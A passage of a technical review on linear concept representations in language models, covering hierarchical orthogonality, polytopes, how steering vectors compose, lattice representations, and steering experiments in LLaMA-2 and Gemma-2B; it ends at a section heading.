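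Concept vectors also give a vector for contrasts that have no word pairs. The difference v(bird) − v(mammal) has a dot product of b(bird)² with every bird word, −b(mammal)² with every mammal word and zero with everything else. Adding it raises every bird word relative to every mammal word by the same amount and leaves choices among birds, or among mammals, unchanged, so it represents the contrast mammal to bird. The lengths are essential for determining which vectors are orthogonal, but not for this result, since 5v(bird) − v(mammal) would also raise every bird word equally relative to every mammal word.

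### Hierarchical orthogonality

The paper's main theorem consists of four statements about parents and children. They assume that exact concept vectors exist for all the attributes involved.

| Part | In words | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A parent is orthogonal to the difference between its child and itself | v(w)·(v(z) − v(w)) = 0, with z under w | animal; mammal minus animal |
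| (b) | A parent is orthogonal to a contrast between two of its children | v(w)·(v(z₁) − v(z₀)) = 0, with z₀ and z₁ under w | animal; mammal to bird |
| (c) | A contrast is orthogonal to a contrast between children of one of its sides | (v(w₁) − v(w₀))·(v(z₁) − v(z₀)) = 0, with z₀ and z₁ under the same side | plant to animal; mammal to bird |
| (d) | Successive steps down a hierarchy are orthogonal | (v(w₁) − v(w₀))·(v(w₂) − v(w₁)) = 0, with w₂ under w₁ under w₀ | animal minus organism; mammal minus animal |

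To prove part (a), take "animal" as the parent and "dog" as the child. The theorem on lengths gives the dot products of the vectors with each kind of token:

| Vector | Dog words | Other animals | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(animal) | b(animal)² | b(animal)² | 0 |
| v(dog) | b(dog)² | 0 | 0 |
| v(dog) − v(animal) | b(dog)² − b(animal)² | −b(animal)² | 0 |

Adding v(dog) − v(animal) raises every dog word against every other animal by b(dog)². It therefore steers the contrast from "some other animal" to "dog". This contrast is subordinate to "animal", so adding v(animal) must leave it unchanged, which means that v(animal) has a dot product of zero with the contrast's unembedding direction. In the chosen coordinates, a concept's unembedding direction is also its steering direction, and for this contrast that is v(dog) − v(animal). Hence

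v(animal)·(v(dog) − v(animal)) = 0

The original definition of the causal inner product is not enough to get from the unembedding direction to the steering direction. That definition, which *When Language Representations Interact* also uses, covers only causally separable concepts, and "animal" is not causally separable from "dog rather than another animal".

An example with three words shows that the extra requirement matters. Suppose "oak" is at (0, 0), "owl" at (1, 0) and "dog" at (1, 1). Then v(animal) = (1, 0) and v(dog) = (0, 1) are exact concept vectors, but their difference, v(dog) − v(animal) = (−1, 1), has a cosine of −0.71 with v(animal). A change of coordinates can move "owl" to (1, −1) and leave the other two words in place. The model's behaviour is the same and v(animal) is still (1, 0), but v(dog) becomes (1, 1). The difference is now (0, 1), which is orthogonal to v(animal).

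So exact concept vectors do not guarantee a right angle. The inner product must also treat subordinate concepts the same way as separable ones, and whitening does not ensure this. Whitening places the three words at the corners of an equilateral triangle, which gives a cosine of −0.5 instead of 0. The discrepancy shrinks toward zero as many more non-animal words are added, each with its own dimension.

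The other parts need little more work. Part (a) is equivalent to v(w)·v(z) = |v(w)|², where |v| is the length of v. Subtracting this equation for one child from the same equation for another gives part (b). Multiplying out the product in part (d) gives

|v(w₁)|² − |v(w₁)|² − |v(w₀)|² + |v(w₀)|² = 0

For part (c), v(animal) is orthogonal to the mammal-to-bird contrast by part (b). Mammals and birds both fall under "not a plant", so v(plant) is also orthogonal to this contrast, by the same use of the causal inner product as in the proof of part (a).

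The theorem also makes a prediction about lengths. Because the parent and the remaining part of the child are at right angles, Pythagoras' theorem gives

|v(z)|² = |v(w)|² + |v(z) − v(w)|²

A child's vector is therefore longer than its parent's, unless the two are identical. The cosine between parent and child equals the parent's length divided by the child's.

### An example with six words

Consider a vocabulary of "dog", "owl", "trout", "oak", "rose" and "fern", whose vectors are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is orthogonal to all the others. The first three words are animals and the last three are plants. Write each word for its vector. The concept vector for "dog" is dog itself, and the vector for "animal" is

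animal = (dog + owl + trout)/3

Its dot product with each animal word is 1/3 and with each plant word 0. Its length is √(1/3), or about 0.58, and the square of that length is 1/3, as the theorem requires. Subtracting it from the child gives

dog − animal = (2 dog − owl − trout)/3

The dot product of this difference with animal is (2 − 1 − 1)/9 = 0, so part (a) holds. The squared lengths of animal (1/3) and the difference (2/3) add up to that of dog (1).

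The sum dog + owl + trout, without dividing by three, has the same direction as animal, so it is equally good as a concept direction. But subtracting it from dog leaves −owl − trout, whose dot product with the sum is −2. For a positive multiple c(dog + owl + trout), the dot product with dog − c(dog + owl + trout) is c − 3c², which is zero only when c = 1/3.

| Vector used for "animal" | Length | Cosine with dog minus that vector |
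|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (dog + owl + trout) | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| (dog + owl + trout)/3 | 0.58 | 0 |
| (dog + owl + trout)/√3 | 1 | −0.46 |
| dog + owl + trout | 1.73 | −0.82 |

The third row matters in practice because researchers often rescale all concept vectors to length 1. If a parent vector and a child vector both have length 1 and their cosine is ρ, then the cosine between the parent and the difference vector (child minus parent) is −√((1 − ρ)/2), which is zero only if the parent and child are identical. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, rescale their vectors this way and set the steering strength separately. This is a reasonable way to steer from one sibling to another, but the rescaled vectors cannot be used to test part (a).

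Part (b) can fail when the children's vectors have different lengths. The parent's length does not matter, because every multiple of dog + owl + trout is orthogonal to owl − dog. But doubling only the vector for "owl" changes the contrast to 2 owl − dog, whose dot product with animal is 1/3 rather than 0.

The length that makes the vectors orthogonal differs from the length that makes steering effects equal. Adding dog raises the log-odds of "dog" against every other word by 1. Adding the unscaled sum raises the log-odds of every animal against every plant by 1, while adding the theorem's animal vector raises them by only 1/3. Using the unscaled sum would therefore give each concept vector the same effect on its own concept, but lose the orthogonality. The theorem's length measures how far apart words with and without the attribute are in the model, and a steering strength still has to be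 chosen on other grounds.

This arithmetic doesn't depend on what the words mean. It works just as well for an invented category of "dog", "oak" and "fern", and *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that results of this kind are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

### Categories as polytopes

A category such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} has one concept vector for each value. The paper represents the category by the convex hull of these vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights. This hull is a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and its corners are among the concept vectors. For "dog", "owl" and "trout" in the example, it is an equilateral triangle.

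The theorem on lengths implies that tokens cluster when projected onto the space spanned by the differences between the concept vectors. All mammals project to one point, all birds to another, and all tokens outside the category to zero. In the example, this space is a plane, "dog" projects to (2 dog − owl − trout)/3, and the three plants project to zero. Adding any vector in the plane to a context embedding can therefore change the relative probabilities of the animals but not those of the plants.

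The definition also allows arbitrary collections, such as dog, sandwich and running. To study natural categories, Park, Choe and colleagues consider attributes that exclude one another and that the model can control freely, meaning that every probability distribution over the attributes has a context embedding that produces it. This must mean every distribution without zeros, since a softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. Under this condition, they prove that k concept vectors form a simplex with k corners.

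Their argument for three values is geometric. If the three vectors lay on one line, no movement along it could make the third value more likely without changing the odds between the first two. If they form a triangle, moving towards the third corner at right angles to the opposite side leaves those odds unchanged. The same argument extends to more values, one at a time.

Requiring the vectors to form a simplex adds nothing once exact concept vectors exist. Suppose a weighted sum of the vectors for mutually exclusive attributes equals zero. Its dot product with a mammal word is the weight of "mammal" times b(mammal)², because all other terms vanish, so that weight must be zero. The same argument applies to every other weight, so the vectors are linearly independent and therefore form a simplex. The vectors for dog, sandwich and running form one too, so the shape does not distinguish natural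 categories from arbitrary ones. Even a handful of random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost certainly form a simplex.

Independence also limits how many values a category can have. Park, Choe and colleagues work mainly with Gemma-2B, whose vectors have 2,048 dimensions. In that model, a category with 3,000 mutually exclusive values, such as a long list of surnames, cannot have an exact concept vector for every value.

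### Sums of orthogonal parts

Hierarchical orthogonality and polytopes combine into one picture, in which the vector for a narrow concept is a sum of orthogonal parts, one for each level. Suppose the example's vocabulary also contains words for things that are not organisms, in further dimensions. The vector for "organism" is then the average of the six words, and

dog = organism + (animal − organism) + (dog − animal)

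The three parts are orthogonal, and their squared lengths are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The six dimensions divide in the same way, with one for "organism", one for the plant-to-animal contrast, two for the triangle of animals and two for the triangle of plants. The whole space is the direct sum of these subspaces, meaning that every vector in it can be written in exactly one way as a sum of one vector from each.

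A category with k values generally takes up k − 1 dimensions, at right angles to its parent's vector. Park, Choe and colleagues recommend that methods for finding concepts look for the parent's vector and each child's difference from it. The vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap heavily, which makes them hard to disentangle, but animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal should be easier to separate.

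*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* describes a network that represents a narrow concept as a sum of vectors. The vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector for being a corgi rather than some other dog. Each parent feature has its own small autoencoder, which works in a low-dimensional space. This autoencoder runs only when the parent feature is active, and it selects a single child, which corresponds to one corner of the polytope. Training does not force the parent's vector to be orthogonal to its children's space, so the design relies on narrow concepts being sums but does not test orthogonality.

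Two concepts with the same parent need not have a high cosine. In the six-word example, the vectors for dog and owl both contain the vector for animal, yet they are orthogonal, because their other parts, dog − animal and owl − animal, have a dot product of −1/3, which exactly cancels the 1/3 from the shared part. Park, Choe and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer from the shared "animal" vector that "bird" and "mammal" should have a substantial cosine. A high cosine between siblings in a real model would be evidence of something beyond hierarchical orthogonality, perhaps that similar animals have similar word vectors.

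The right angles therefore hold only between levels. Within a level, dog − animal and owl − animal have a cosine of −0.5 in the example. With k children arranged just as symmetrically, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), which is only −0.01 for 101 children. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) calls a similar pattern "conditional orthogonality", with exact orthogonality across levels and near-orthogonality within a level. It tests whether sparse autoencoders can recover hierarchical concepts from artificial data with this structure.

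### What the theorem assumes

An exact concept vector must satisfy a condition on the projection of each of Gemma-2B's roughly 256,000 tokens, but it has only 2,048 adjustable entries. Such a vector exists only if the unembedding vectors are already arranged very regularly. Park, Choe and colleagues expect training to produce only approximate concept vectors, with projections that scatter around b and 0 by an amount that is small compared with b.

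Even a small spread can matter for strong steering. Suppose the projections of animal words have a standard deviation of 10% of b, and we add enough of the animal vector to raise the average animal word by 10 in log-odds. The log-odds between two randomly chosen animals then typically shift by about 1.4, which changes the odds between them by a factor of about four. The exact theorem rules out this off-target effect on the children.

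The theorem also treats a concept as a set of single tokens and assumes that whether a token has an attribute does not depend on context. But an ambiguous word such as "seal" has the same unembedding vector whether the text is about an animal or an envelope. The theorem also does not cover names made of several tokens. Sakata and colleagues give the example of Babe Ruth as a baseball player, and use vectors from earlier layers to study such hierarchies. *Frame Representation Hypothesis* (2024) represents a word by the vectors of all its tokens, called a frame, and finds that these vectors are linearly independent for more than 99% of words. Because a frame is not a single vector, the theorem on lengths does not carry over directly.

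Finally, the children's tokens must be a subset of the parent's. If the list of animals in the six-word example left out "dog", the animal vector would be (owl + trout)/2, and its cosine with dog minus animal would be −0.58. Concepts can be nested by definition even when their data are not. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed vectors for mathematical structures from texts about each one. Every abelian group is a group, but texts about abelian groups are not a subset of the texts about groups, and many of the names have several tokens. Part (a) did not hold for these concepts, even with the estimator of Park, Choe and colleagues. This does not contradict the theorem, whose assumptions are not met, but it means that a logical hierarchy alone is not enough to produce the right angles.

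## Which pairs should compose and which should not

By the theorem on lengths, adding an attribute's concept vector raises the score of every word that has the attribute by b² and leaves all other scores unchanged. When several vectors are added, each word gains b² for every added attribute it has, and the softmax gives more probability to words with higher total scores. A sum of two vectors therefore acts like "and" if the vocabulary has words with both attributes, since those words gain the most, and like "or" if it has none, since words with either attribute then gain.

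### Separable contrasts and contrasts at different levels

Language and sex are the standard example of a pair that composes. If "king" is at (0, 0), "queen" at (1, 0), "roi" at (1, 1) and "reine" at (2, 1), the selective vector for male to female is (1, −1) and the one for English to French is (0, 1). Their sum, (1, 0), raises the scores of "queen" and "roi" by 1 and the score of "reine" by 2. Park and colleagues state the effect of each vector alone, and the effect of the sum follows because log-odds effects add. Without "reine" in the vocabulary, the sum would raise "queen" and "roi" equally and so would mean "female or French", which is why causal separability requires all four combinations to exist.

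Separable contrasts can also lie within one category. Park, Choe and colleagues mention bird to mammal and living in a house to living in water, neither of which is subordinate to the other. The words "parrot", "penguin", "cat" and "whale" cover the four combinations. If their vectors are orthonormal, the contrasts are

mammal − bird = (cat + whale − parrot − penguin)/2

water − house = (penguin + whale − parrot − cat)/2

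These directions are orthogonal, and their sum is whale − parrot. The sum favours "whale", the mammal that lives in water, and does not favour either "cat" or "penguin" over the other.

A broad contrast, such as plant to animal, should also compose with a contrast within one of its categories, such as mammal to bird. In the example with six orthonormal words, let "dog" stand for the mammals and "owl" for the birds. Adding the vector animal − plant raises the log-odds of every animal over every plant by 2/3 and doesn't change the odds between "owl" and "dog". Adding owl − dog then raises the log-odds of "owl" over "dog" by 2, as it would by itself. Park, Choe and colleagues state both that the broad vector leaves the narrower contrast unchanged and that the two vectors are orthogonal.

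The protection does not work in the other direction, because steering between two animals can change the probability of an animal. Adding owl − dog raises the score of "owl" relative to "oak" by 1, lowers that of "dog" by 1 and leaves that of "trout" unchanged. The right angle only means that these changes average to zero. Nava and Wyart describe a stronger ideal, in which steering between bird and fish does not change the probability of an animal at all. No fixed vector can achieve this in every context. In a context that allows only "owl" and "oak", the probability of an animal stays the same only if the vector changes both scores equally. The same holds for "dog" and "oak", so the vector would have to change the scores of "owl" and "dog" equally too, and could not steer between them.

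Adding the narrow vector can substantially change the odds between the broad groups. If all six words start with equal scores, adding 3(owl − dog) raises the log-odds of the animals as a group over the plants by 1.95. The broad vector doesn't change the narrow choice, so anyone combining the two contrasts could set the narrow one first and then correct the broad one.

### Counting the parent twice

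Adding the vectors for "animal" and "dog" may look like a way to ask for an animal that is a dog. But the dog vector already contains the animal vector, so the sum is

animal + dog = 2 animal + (dog − animal)

This raises "dog" over the plants by 4/3, and "owl" and "trout" by 1/3. The dog vector alone raises "dog" by 1 and leaves the other animals unchanged. The odds of "dog" over "owl" change by 1 in both cases, so the error is an extra 1/3 for every animal over the plants. The error grows with the number of levels, because adding the organism, animal and dog vectors counts the organism vector three times and the step from organism to animal twice.

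The correct sum is animal + (dog − animal), which equals dog. Splitting it into parts is useful for giving each level a different strength, as in a·animal + c·(dog − animal). Adding animal and dog at equal strength sets a = 2 and c = 1, usually unintentionally. This double counting of animal is another reason to use the child-minus-parent differences that Park, Choe and colleagues recommend, though they do not state this reason explicitly.

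Contrasts can overlap in the same way. The oak-to-dog contrast is neither subordinate to the plant-to-animal contrast nor separable from it, since changing "oak" to "dog" also changes a plant into an animal. Their vectors have a cosine of 0.58. Adding the two vectors raises "dog" over "oak" by 8/3, of which 2 comes from the oak-to-dog vector and 2/3 from the plant-to-animal vector.

In real models, even the corrected parts interfere slightly. Nava and Wyart found that the child-minus-parent difference in Gemma 2B is nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent, so changing the strength of the child's part would also change the parent's part a little. They found the same in vectors computed from an idealised, noise-free model of word statistics.

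### Siblings and contrasts that share a value

The sum dog + owl raises the scores of "dog" and "owl" by 1 relative to every other word and leaves the odds between them unchanged, so it means "dog or owl". No word is both, so no word's score is raised twice. Starting from equal scores, adding 3(dog + owl) gives each of the two words a probability of about 45%. If the context already made "dog" four times as likely as "owl", that ratio would not change.

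Removing the parent changes the meaning of the sum:

(dog − animal) + (owl − animal) = (dog + owl − 2 trout)/3 = −(trout − animal)

The two sibling differences add up to the negative of the third, so their sum means "an animal other than a trout". The sum raises "dog" and "owl" by 1 over "trout" but by only 1/3 over the plants. With more than three siblings, the sum of two differences equals the negative of the sum of all the others. The differences cancel exactly because the example is symmetric. If some children have more words than others, the differences cancel only when each is weighted by its child's number of words.

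English to French and English to Russian, which are not causally separable, share a starting value. Suppose the vectors for the languages are orthonormal and form a regular simplex, in which all edges have equal length. The contrasts french − english and russian − english are then two edges that meet at a corner of an equilateral triangle, so their cosine is 1/2. Each vector moves the other contrast half as much as its own. Their sum is

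french + russian − 2 english

which raises both French and Russian words over English ones by 3, rather than the 2 that each contrast would produce alone. It does not change the odds between French and Russian. The output moves away from English, but the sum gives no reason to prefer either of the other languages.

Contrasts that share a value can also form a chain. Adding the English to French vector to the French to German vector gives the English to German vector, because the vector for French cancels. This sum is useful but doesn't meet the criterion for additive composition, since each vector cancels half of the other's effect. Park and colleagues study the contrasts English to French, French to German, French to Spanish and German to Spanish. Five of the six pairs of these contrasts share a language, so each of those five would have a cosine of 1/2 or −1/2 in a regular simplex.

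The remaining pair, English to French and German to Spanish, would have a cosine of zero. Each vector would then keep its full effect on its own log-odds when the two are added, so the first two equations of the criterion would hold. But no word is both French and Spanish, and the sum favours the two languages equally. Additive composition in log-odds therefore does not guarantee that any output expresses both concepts.

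### Opposites, and behaviours without words of their own

Whether joy and sadness should compose depends on how the concepts are defined. If they form a single contrast, the vector from joy to sadness is the negative of the vector from sadness to joy, so the two cancel when added. If each is an attribute with its own set of words, adding both vectors makes joyful and sad words more likely relative to all others. Words with both attributes, perhaps "bittersweet", gain the most.

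Two siblings in a hierarchy can have orthogonal vectors, as dog and owl do, and the opposition between them appears once one subtracts their parent's vector. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that opposites should have negatively correlated vectors, and objects that the measured vectors for joy and sadness are nearly orthogonal. Their parent is emotion, so the opposition appears between joy − emotion and sadness − emotion. If emotions are equally spaced, the cosine between these two differences is −1 when joy and sadness are the only emotions, but only −0.2 when there are six.

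Adding the difference sadness − joy makes sad words more likely relative to joyful ones, and subtracting it does the reverse, whatever the angle between the two vectors. The critique's further claim, that steering both ways is impossible when opposites are orthogonal, is true of the joy vector used by itself, because subtracting it makes joyful words less likely without favouring sad words over neutral ones.

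Neither theory makes a prediction for a behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that it is unclear how to define sycophancy or truthfulness with pairs of single tokens. The word "yes" can be flattery after one question and the truth after another. Without a fixed set of words, there is no gap b and therefore no concept vector with a definite length. Log-odds effects at the output layer still sum for any vectors, but we can't infer from this whether the resulting text is sycophantic.

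Word pairs can also be ambiguous. According to the critique, "king" and "queen" differ in sex, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Estimating two of these contrasts from this pair alone would give the same vector for both, and adding them would only double it. Telling the concepts apart requires more pairs, such as "man" and "woman".

### Independence, orthogonality and separability

These verdicts rely on three properties that are easy to confuse. Vectors are linearly independent if none of them is a linear combination of the others. Orthogonality depends on the inner product, while linear independence does not. Causal separability concerns which combinations of values exist, and involves no geometry.

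If the unembedding directions of several contrasts are linearly independent, each contrast has a selective steering vector, which moves that contrast and leaves the others in the list unchanged. When two directions are nearly parallel, though, this vector has to be long. For two directions of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99, the shortest vector that moves the first log-odds by 1 and the second by 0 has a length of about 7. A vector this long may have large effects on concepts outside the list. The directions for French to German, German to Spanish and French to Spanish are not linearly independent in the simplex, because the first two add up to the third.

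Under a causal inner product, separable contrasts are orthogonal if each has an unembedding direction, but orthogonal concepts are not always separable. The vectors for "dog" and "owl" are orthogonal, although nothing is both a dog and an owl. The English-to-French and German-to-Spanish contrasts are also orthogonal but not separable. A cosine near zero is therefore not evidence that two concepts can occur together.

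Contrasts without an unembedding direction can even be separable and compose without being orthogonal. Suppose the vocabulary of "parrot", "penguin", "cat" and "whale" also contains "dog", a second mammal that lives in houses. The contrasts become

mammal − bird = (cat + dog + whale)/3 − (parrot + penguin)/2

water − house = (penguin + whale)/2 − (parrot + cat + dog)/3

The cosine between mammal − bird and water − house is now −1/6. But adding mammal − bird doesn't change the odds of "whale" over "cat" or of "penguin" over "parrot", and adding water − house doesn't change the odds between words that differ only in class. The cosine is negative because a larger share of the mammals than of the birds live in houses. This imbalance does affect total probabilities. If all five words start out equally likely, the animals that live in water have 40% of the probability. Adding more and more of mammal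 − bird lowers their share towards 33%.

### Combining concepts as regions

The lattice representation hypothesis, which Xiong proposed in March 2026, treats conjunction and disjunction as operations on regions of the vector space. It uses formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory that starts from a table of objects and their attributes. A concept in this theory is a set of objects and the attributes they all share, where no other object has all of those attributes. For example, "eagle" has more attributes than "bird" and applies to fewer objects.

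The concepts in such a table form a lattice, an ordered collection in which any two members have a meet and a join. The meet of two concepts is the broadest concept that falls under both, and it has every attribute that either one has. The join is the narrowest concept that covers both, and it has only the attributes they share.

Xiong connects the table to a language model by giving each attribute a direction d and a threshold τ. An object with vector x has the attribute if x·d ≥ τ. The vectors that meet this condition form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A concept with several attributes is the region where their half-spaces overlap. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal, the origin can be moved to a point that lies on every boundary.

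The meet is the region where both conditions hold, and reaching it requires raising only the projections that fall short of their thresholds. Addition can also raise a projection that already meets its threshold. Suppose a vector has projections of 3 and −1 on two attributes whose thresholds are both zero. To reach the meet, only the second projection has to rise, by 1. Adding a vector that raises both projections by 1 reaches the boundary too, but it unnecessarily raises the first to 4. A positive sum of projections doesn't guarantee that both conditions hold. Projections of 3 and −1 have the same sum as projections of 1 and 1, but only the second pair satisfies both conditions.

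Lattice meets don't double count. The meet of "animal" and "dog" is "dog", as is the meet of "dog" with itself, whereas adding the dog vector twice doubles its effect. The meet of "dog" and "owl" contains no words, but a context embedding can still lie in the corresponding region of the vector space. If both thresholds are 1/2, the vector dog + owl lies in both half-spaces, and using it as a context embedding makes "dog" and "owl" equally likely.

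The join also differs from the sum dog + owl because it covers every object that has all the attributes dogs and owls share. If the only shared attribute in the table is being an animal, the join includes "trout", which the sum excludes.

Xiong's theorem that a lattice exists is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because every table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even one built from random directions and thresholds. The evidence has to come from how well the model's table matches an independent one. Xiong took five domains from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and had GPT-4o choose attributes and label the objects. The animal domain has 7,342 objects and 100 attributes. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the half-spaces recovered GPT-4o's labels with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 70–83%, compared with 45–50% for random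 directions.

Xiong then used each concept's projections on the attributes to predict which concepts fall under which. The F1 scores were 57–77%, higher than a simpler baseline's in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and domain. These results support the claim that attributes correspond to half-spaces, at least for attributes that another language model can label.

The test closest to addition ranked candidate words for the meet and join of 200 pairs of concepts from each domain. One baseline ranked candidates by their similarity to the average of the two concepts' vectors, which has the same direction as their sum. The lattice method ranked the correct words higher. However, every pair had a common descendant in WordNet, which excludes siblings such as dog and owl. The test also covers only finding a word for a combination, not steering a model towards it.

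The formulas behind this test also seem to be reversed. They give the meet the smaller of the two concepts' projections on each attribute and the join the larger. But the meet should have every attribute that either concept has, so it needs the larger projection. Xiong's examples don't settle whether the formulas are wrong. The top words for the meet of "horse" and "zebra" include "pony", "stallion" and "mare", none of which is a zebra. They look more like words closely related to "horse" than like a conjunction of the two concepts.

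Xiong suggests steering towards a meet to enforce two attributes and towards a join to make the output more general, but does not test this. The directions that define the half-spaces are probes, so adding them could disturb other concepts. The lattice specifies where a vector should end up, but moving it there would still require steering vectors that leave other concepts unchanged.

The table compares addition with the meet for each kind of pair. "Stated" marks claims made in the cited papers, and "derived" marks claims that follow from their theorems or from the symmetric examples. The entries for the meet use Xiong's definitions.

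| Pair | Effect of the sum on log-odds | Verdict on adding | Basis | Meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male to female; English to French | Each contrast moves by its own amount | Composes | Single effects stated, sum derived | French words for women |
| Plant to animal; mammal to bird | The child contrast moves by its own amount; single animals also shift against plants, by zero on average | Composes, but the child contrast leaks into the parent | Right angle stated, leak derived | Birds |
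| Animal; dog | "Dog" gains 4/3 over plants, other animals 1/3 | Counts the parent twice | Use of differences stated, double counting derived | Dog |
| Dog; owl | Both gain 1 over all other words | "Dog or owl" | Derived | No word |
| Dog minus animal; owl minus animal | Both gain 1 over "trout" and 1/3 over plants | "An animal other than a trout" | Derived | No word |
| English to French; English to Russian | Both languages gain 3 over English, and neither gains over the other | Leaves English without choosing | Lack of separability stated, rest derived | No word |
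| Joy; sadness, as two attributes | Both gain over other words | "Joy or sadness", or both if a word has both | Derived | Words with both attributes, if any |
| Sadness to joy; joy to sadness | None | The vectors cancel | Derived | No word |
| Sycophancy; any other behaviour | Undefined for the behaviour | No prediction | Lack of a definition stated | Defined only if someone labels texts for both |

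## Measurements and interventions at the output layer

The theory predicts that some concept directions are at right angles to each other and that others overlap. Park and colleagues tested its predictions about word-pair contrasts in LLaMA-2, and Park, Choe and colleagues tested its predictions about hierarchies in Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Both groups measured the unembedding vectors, then steered the models with the directions they found.

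### Do word pairs share a direction?

Most of the 27 contrasts in the LLaMA-2 study come from the Bigger Analogy Test Set, a collection of word pairs for testing analogies. Ten concern verb forms and words derived from verbs, such as "begin" and "beginner". Four are language pairs, and one matches common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" with "terrible". Every word had to be a single token, which left some lists short. There are 63 pairs for noun to plural, but only 11 for male to female and four for pronoun to possessive.

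For each contrast, Park and colleagues averaged the differences between the unembedding vectors of the paired words. To test a pair such as "king" and "queen", they left it out of the average and projected its difference onto the resulting direction, using the causal inner product. Otherwise the difference would point partly along the average just because the average included it. For example, n orthogonal differences of equal length each have a cosine of 1/√n with their average, which is 0.5 for four pairs and 0.3 for eleven. As a baseline, they projected the differences within 100,000 random word pairs onto the same directions.

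For 26 of the 27 contrasts, the real pairs lay much further along the direction than the random ones. The exception was thing to part, which had 13 pairs such as "bus" and "seats". The appendix mentions thing to part only as an example of the contrasts that failed, so there may have been others.

These results are good evidence that each contrast has a common direction, but weaker evidence that the individual differences are parallel, as the exact definition requires. The average difference equals the average of the second words minus the average of the first words, so it stays the same if one pairs "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen". Re-pairing also changes the average projection very little, except in short lists. A contrast can pass the test if its second words have something in common that its first words lack. This may be why thing to color, with pairs such as "ant" and "black",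 passed and thing to part did not. Color words resemble one another, while the parts of different things have little in common.

Tokenization adds noise that the study could not remove. The French words "bas" and "est" are also fragments of English words such as "basalt" and "estuary", so the same vector has to represent both the French word and the English fragment.

### Angles between the contrasts

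The 27 contrasts form 351 pairs. Park and colleagues plot the absolute value of each pair's causal inner product in a heatmap and report that most pairs are nearly orthogonal, though they set no numerical threshold for "nearly". The larger values form blocks, most clearly among the verb contrasts and among the language contrasts.

Much of this pattern arises because the contrasts share values, among the verb contrasts as well as the language contrasts. The first six contrasts cover every pairing of four verb forms, "add", "adds", "adding" and "added", so 12 of the 15 pairs of contrasts share a form. Two differences that share an end point have a cosine of about 1/2 even when all the vectors are random, so the blocks alone are weak evidence about meaning.

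The contrast from lower to upper case overlaps with every language contrast except French to Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalizes all nouns, English only proper nouns, and French and Spanish have similar conventions. Language and capitalization are not independent for nouns, because of the four combinations of French or German with lower or upper case, lower-case German is a spelling mistake and therefore rare. Adding a French-to-German vector will therefore probably produce some extra capital letters.

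The appendix compares the causal inner product with the ordinary, or Euclidean, one. In LLaMA-2 the Euclidean inner product already makes most causally separable contrasts nearly orthogonal, which surprised the researchers. The causal inner product still does better, in two opposite ways:

- The contrast from frequent to infrequent words has a high Euclidean inner product with many contrasts that should be separable from it, and whitening makes these values much smaller.
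- English to French has a low Euclidean inner product with the other language contrasts, and whitening raises it for French to German and French to Spanish, which both involve French. It stays near zero for German to Spanish.

The second change is important because critics object that whitening makes almost any two directions orthogonal. Here, for two contrasts that share a language, whitening revealed an overlap that was not visible in the raw vectors.

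In Gemma-2B, the Euclidean heatmap did not reflect the meaning of the concepts, while the causal one still did. Euclidean angles that reflect meaning, as in LLaMA-2, are therefore not a general property of language models. Park and colleagues suggest that the origin of Gemma's vector space may be meaningful, because the model uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens. This cannot be the whole explanation, because each direction in the heatmap is an average of differences between vectors, and moving the origin does not change those differences.

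### Wikipedia texts as a test of the directions

The tests so far used only the stored table of vectors. Park and colleagues also checked whether the directions work as probes on context embeddings, which the rest of the model computes. They took 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia, each cut off just before a chosen word, and computed the dot product of each context embedding with the French-to-Spanish direction. These dot products separated the two languages, while those with the male-to-female direction did not, as expected for an unrelated concept.

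A competent model will almost certainly pass the first half of this test. The dot product of a context embedding with the average difference is proportional to the average log-odds of the Spanish words over their French partners. Any model that expects Spanish words in Spanish text therefore gives a higher value for Spanish passages than for French ones, whether or not the individual differences are parallel. The male-to-female result is more informative, because the arithmetic doesn't prevent that direction from also carrying information about language.

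### From "king" to "queen"

For the steering experiments, Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 for unfinished sentences that "king" should complete, such as "Long live the" and "Arthur was a legendary". They kept the 15 for which LLaMA-2 ranked "king" first. They then added each steering vector to the context embeddings, with strengths α from 0 to 0.4, and tracked the log-odds of "queen" over "king" for sex and of "King" over "king" for capitalization.

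The male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and did not change those of "King" over "king". The lowercase-to-uppercase vector changed only the log-odds of "King" over "king", and the French-to-Spanish vector changed neither. All three results match the theory's predictions. The appendix contains the same plot for the other 24 contrasts.

The study also lists the five most likely next tokens in three of the contexts as the male-to-female vector grows stronger. The table shows the most likely token at each strength.

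| Unfinished sentence | α = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Long live the" | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| "The prince matured and eventually became the" | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a" | king | king | her | woman | woman |

The token "em" begins words such as "emperor". In the last sentence, "her" ranks first although it does not fit after "a". The vector makes female words more likely in general, including some that are ungrammatical in the sentence.

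The full list for "Long live the" also shows an off-target effect. "Queen" ranks above "queen" without steering, but below it at a strength of 0.2 or more. The male-to-female vector must therefore have lowered the log-odds of "Queen" over "queen", which should not change under the theory. The ranks do not show the size of this change, which may have been slight. The plots track only "King" over "king", so they do not show this effect. A vector can be selective for one pair of words and less selective for another pair that differs by the same concept.

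### The same change in every context

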